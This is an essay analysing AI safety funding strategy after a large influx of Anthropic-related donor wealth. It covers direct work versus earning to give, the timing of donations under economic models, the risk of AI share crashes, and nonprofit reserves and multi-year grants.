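New money will probably make direct work more valuable relative to donating. In the Cobb-Douglas model, doubling the field's budget doubles the dollar value of another researcher. *Preparing for a Flush Future* also expects earning to give to become relatively less valuable, and its author planned to tell university students that there may be many more safety jobs by the time they graduate. That advice is riskier for students who can't expect to get one of those jobs, since far more people already complete fellowships than there are advertised posts.

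The difference is probably largest for people who could become grantmakers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says the field will need dozens more. Much of the money grantmakers direct would have been given out without them, but even the $4 million a year in the earlier example is 16 times what the engineer could donate. But very few applicants get these jobs. An engineer who is unsure whether a safety employer would hire them can apply before resigning and keep donating in the meantime.

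## Whether to give now or later

An engineer who donates from a salary can give now or invest the money and give later. A gift today pays for work at its current marginal value. Money invested until 2030 may grow, and the field may by then have more people who can use it, but other donors will probably be giving more too. Hazell expected AI safety grants to pass $1 billion a year soon and potentially reach several billion.

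### How much a delay has to earn

Suppose the field spends $1 billion this year and its annual spending rises to $5 billion over the next four years. If returns are logarithmic, the last dollar spent then will do a fifth as much good as the last dollar spent today. A donor who waits until then must turn each dollar into five to do as much good as by giving now.

The Cobb-Douglas model gives a less extreme answer because it includes people as well as money. The value of another dollar is proportional to (T/M)^0.5, where T is the number of experienced staff and M is the budget. If the budget rises fivefold while the number of staff doubles, a dollar is worth (2/5)^0.5, or about 0.63, of what it was. A donor who waits would then need the money to grow to about 1.6 times its original amount to do as much good as giving now.

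| Assumption | Value of a dollar in four years (today = 1) | What each invested dollar must become | Yearly return needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns | 0.20 | $5.00 | 50% |
| Cobb-Douglas, same number of staff | 0.45 | $2.24 | 22% |
| Cobb-Douglas, twice as many staff | 0.63 | $1.58 | 12% |
| Cobb-Douglas, five times as many staff | 1.00 | $1.00 | 0% |

A later dollar is worth less because other people's spending grows. If spending stayed at $1 billion and the number of staff doubled, a later dollar would be worth 1.41 times as much as a dollar now, and a donor would gain by waiting even without interest. If spending jumped to $5 billion instead of rising steadily, the logarithmic rule would at first overstate the fall in the value of a later dollar.

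Having more experienced staff later strengthens the case for waiting, but somebody has to pay to train them. If every donor waited for the number of experienced people to double, it wouldn't double, and the required return would be 2.2 times instead of 1.6. Waiting therefore works best for a donor who can rely on others to give now.

The table also assumes that the money will still be useful in four years. If the chance of that is only 50 per cent, the money has to grow to twice the amount in every row, which raises the 12 per cent a year in the third row to 33 per cent.

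*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) applied this kind of reasoning a year before the company's listing. Its author usually gave away 50 per cent, but was considering using savings to give more because Anthropic employees with similar priorities might soon donate billions of dollars. The median forecast on a prediction market was then for a listing in June 2027. The company listed about seven months earlier, which left less time to give before the new money arrived.

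### A model of the best spending rate

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate how quickly AI safety donors should spend. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money, earns a return on whatever is unspent, and divides spending between research and influencing how companies and governments develop AI. The funder wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, but doesn't know when it will arrive.

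In the model, spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with diminishing returns. Cook guessed that doubling a year's spending would produce 23 per cent more progress that year for research and 15 per cent more for influence. If the guess for research is right, an extra dollar of research spending in a year with five times today's budget would add about a third as much as it does now. Influence loses half its value in about three years and gets more expensive as other groups compete for it. The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness. As preparedness increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

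The funder starts with $4 billion. This capital grows by 20 per cent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 per cent, roughly the historical return on large American companies' shares. (That return would fall short of even the 12 per cent in the timing example.)

The best spending rate depended mostly on when AGI was likely to arrive and how hard it would be to make safe. The table below gives the average share of the funder's capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The essay gives more than one figure for some of the hard cases.

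| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Donors were then spending at most 3 per cent of their capital a year, so every figure in the table meant spending faster. Compared with spending a constant 4 per cent a year, the best schedule raised the expected chance of success by 39 per cent in the medium case with AGI around 2030, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with AGI around 2050.

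The S-shaped curve helps explain the bottom row. If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, a funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close, the funder has no time to save. A richer funder should spend a larger share of its money each year, since it can reach the steep part sooner. This matters for AI safety donors, who are suddenly much richer.

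Other changes had more predictable effects. The best spending rate fell when Cook and Corlouer assumed that capital would grow more slowly, though it stayed above the rate at which donors were spending. It rose when they assumed a greater risk that another catastrophe would make the work useless. One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought their figure for this risk, 2 per cent a year, was far too high. The reader was also surprised that the most intense effort began only after the most likely year for AGI in every result, and wondered whether this counted against the whole model.

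The model's most important weakness is its assumption that returns to spending never change. Cook and Corlouer recognised that funders lacked people to vet projects and projects that could use a lot of money, and that grantmakers could ease both shortages by starting new projects. Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's match were worth $70 billion in November 2026. If a fifth of that went to AI safety, spending 30 per cent of the resulting $14 billion in a year would add $4.2 billion to a field that now gets a little over $1 billion from donors. A funder who followed the model literally would run into shortages of grantmakers and supervisors, which the model leaves out.

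The model's inputs, of which there are about 40, are also rough, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some. The model assumes that wealth grows smoothly. Cook based the $4 billion on about $32 billion of wealth in the effective altruism movement, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

Still, two different models also favour early spending. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors who choose a budget once a decade and still value any money left after AGI. They should spend faster if they expect AGI sooner, though less aggressively than if leftover money were worthless to them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled how an AI company should divide its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its systems more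 capable. Under Gan's baseline assumptions, safety research that takes computing power from customers should come disproportionately early, because what researchers learn reduces the danger at every later stage. In one case this cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Gan's model is about computing power inside a company, so it supports the general reason for acting early but doesn't show what percentage donors should spend.

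### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell has argued that many donors should wait, perhaps for generations, because invested money grows and later donors will know more about how to use it (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*). At 5 per cent a year, $1 million becomes about $11.5 million in 50 years. Trammell accepts that a fund could lose its money or that society's values could change, but thinks the likely benefits outweigh these risks.

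Trammell's argument also depends on what other donors do. A patient donor cares as much about good done in 50 years as about good done today, while most donors are impatient and prefer to see results soon. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), Trammell points out that a patient donor must consider that paying for something now may lead impatient donors to spend less on it. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), Trammell modelled what happens when both kinds of donor support the same cause. In the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing at first and impatient donors spend nothing later.

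AI safety differs from this in two ways. First, even a perfectly patient donor may want to spend quickly, because safety research does little good once people have built and released a dangerous system. Second, other people's money comes early in Trammell's simplest cases, so a patient donor does the most good by giving later. In AI safety, a lot of that money can't arrive before spring 2027, when most of the Anthropic lock-ups end. A donor who follows Trammell's advice to allow for other people's spending could therefore reasonably give before then.

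Waiting to give makes more sense for a donor who thinks AGI is decades away, or who cares about problems that will remain after it arrives. Saving part of a budget also makes sense if the field will soon be much better at using money. Someone has to pay for that improvement, so even a patient donor has a reason to fund grantmakers and supervisors now.

### What the forecasts of late 2026 change

When Cook and Corlouer wrote, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2040. Four years later, some informed forecasters expect it much sooner. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year unless developers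 slow down. If the chance stayed at a third each year, the median arrival would be about 20 months away, compared with roughly eight years in Cook and Corlouer's shortest scenario.

A forecast like that is a strong reason to give now. Suppose spending doubles to $2 billion next year as new donors arrive, while the number of experienced staff grows by 20 per cent. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a dollar given next year is then worth 0.77 of a dollar given now, so a donor who waits needs a return of 29 per cent over the year to do as much good as giving now. If there is also a one in three chance that the money will come too late to help, the required return rises to about 94 per cent.

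Shorter forecasts also change what funders should pay for. If superintelligence arrives next year, there won't be time to train new supervisors, so for that scenario it would be better to fund more computing power, help for existing supervisors, or policy work that could slow development. But Christiano's forecast leaves a two in three chance that nothing so drastic happens within the year, so training can still be worthwhile. Cook and Corlouer found that funders who expected AGI soon should only occasionally save for the possibility that it comes late. Paying for training now also prepares for a late arrival, without leaving the money idle.

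Short forecasts do give donors one good reason to keep some money. Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to align their successors while AI is rapidly improving itself, and somebody will have to pay for that work. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discusses why donors might spend on AI labour in that period. If AI agents could do the work of experienced researchers, the supply of labour might grow faster than the supply of money. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a tenfold rise in experienced labour and a fivefold rise in spending would make a later dollar worth 1.41 times as much as a dollar today.

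Cook and Corlouer tested a related idea, a "fire alarm", meaning a signal to funders that AGI is near. The model's measure of success rose by 36 per cent if funders could spend 10 per cent of their money in the last six months, and by 56 per cent if they could spend 20 per cent over the last year. Surprisingly, expecting an alarm also made it better to spend faster beforehand. A real donor might miss the alarm, or might hold shares that they can't sell in time. AI companies might also keep their best models for themselves. Money saved for an alarm is therefore much more useful if the donor has cash available, has arranged access to models, and has already paid researchers to prepare the tests that AI agents would need.

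### If AI shares crash

Most of the new money is in AI company shares, so a donor who waits is often betting on those companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers were to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One of about five commenters reported getting an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's own model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that established donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI, in which case they might be unable to replace what newer donors lost.

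A 10 per cent chance of an 80 per cent loss reduces the expected value of the shares by only 8 per cent. The bigger problem is that many donors would lose money at the same time, just as each remaining dollar became more valuable to the field.

Suppose all AI safety donors hold AI shares, which are equally likely to double or halve, and the number of researchers stays the same. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a dollar does 0.71 units of good if the field's budget doubles and 1.41 if it halves. One more dollar invested in AI shares therefore does 1.06 units of good on average. A dollar in an unrelated investment with the same 25 per cent average return does 1.33, because it doesn't lose value when AI shares do.

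One commenter suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be "worth much less in that world". If AI shares fell because progress had stalled, people would have longer to make AI safe. In the example, if a stall halved the value of safety work, AI shares and the unrelated investment would each do 0.88 units of good. If it cut the value by more than half, AI shares would do more good, since they would pay most when the danger was greatest.

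But AI shares could also crash while AI keeps improving. Chen gave the example of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's system. Or competition could wipe out the companies' profits without slowing their research. Safety work would then be as urgent as before, with far less money to pay for it, so donors shouldn't assume a crash would make their money less necessary.

Selling some AI shares and buying shares in other industries reduces this risk, but it may help less than donors hope, because an AI slowdown could hurt those shares too. One commenter reported hearing from Anthropic employees that a slowdown would bring down the whole economy. Cash and short-term government bonds are safer but earn less. A donor who gives now avoids the investment risk if the recipient sells any donated shares.

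A donor who saves money to give later can lose it all before giving it away if it stays in one company. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes a comment suggesting that if donors had listened to Trammell, they might have put much of the FTX money aside. That would have helped only if somebody had first turned it into assets that didn't depend on FTX.

*Proposal Anthropic equity swap*, written before the listing, described another way for employees to give early. An employee would exchange a financial interest in Anthropic shares for cash from an outside donor who wanted to own some. The employee could then donate the cash immediately, and the outside donor would take on the risk. By April 2025 Anthropic wasn't very interested, and lock-up agreements may now rule out similar deals until the agreements expire.

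### Reserves, longer grants and reversible growth

KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026) reports that nonprofits were already preparing to expand when Anthropic's shares began trading. Nonprofits can also plan for their donors' money disappearing, even though they can't choose what those donors own.

Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million a year and gets $8 million of it from donors with AI shares. If those donors cut their giving by 80 per cent, its income falls to $3.6 million. Without a reserve, it has to cut nearly two-thirds of its spending at once. To spread that cut evenly over a year, it needs a reserve of about $3.2 million, nearly four months of normal spending. That would give staff time to finish projects and find other jobs, and the director time to approach new donors.

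Reserves would also leave a lot of money unused. If every organisation in a field that spends $1 billion a year kept four months' spending in reserve, the total would be more than $300 million, which is hard to justify to a donor who expects superintelligence next year. A funder could normally keep one smaller reserve for all its recipients, because they would rarely need it at the same time. But an AI crash could hit most of them at once, so the shared reserve would have to be almost as large as the separate ones combined.

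Multi-year grants let an organisation offer secure jobs, but they protect the organisation only if the funder can keep paying. If a funder promises $9 million over three years and plans to raise the money by selling AI shares each year, the recipient could lose funding if the shares crash. The funder could instead sell enough shares to cover the whole grant when it makes the promise, then pay $3 million a year from the cash. It could still stop paying if the project went badly, but the grant would no longer depend on the share price. FTX's grantees had no such protection when the promised payments stopped.

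Nonprofits can also grow in ways that are easy to reverse. With a single $3 million gift, a research group could hire ten people at $300,000 a year each, but it would need another $3 million the next year to keep them. It could instead hire three people for two years and spend the remaining $1.2 million on computing power and short contracts. If no more money came, it would have fewer people to lay off. Renting computing power and signing short leases would also make it easier to cut back.

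An organisation can be too cautious about long commitments. Experienced researchers may turn down temporary jobs, especially if an AI company offers permanent ones, and a group that never makes long commitments will struggle to train supervisors. Permanent posts therefore make most sense for people the organisation would keep even if it lost much of its income. Fellowships need particular care because a field can go on training people after the money to employ them has stopped growing, as happened after the NIH boom.

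Organisations can also ask for only as much as they can use well. Balsa Research, a small policy group that works mainly on subjects other than AI, received enough money to expand in late 2025 and added a full-time analyst in May 2026. Balsa asks for $650,000 in its fundraising letter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Giving Tuesday*), enough to grow about as fast as its staff think is realistic over the next 12 months. A donor with more than that to give could promise a second payment for the following year and hold it in cash until Balsa has made its next hires.
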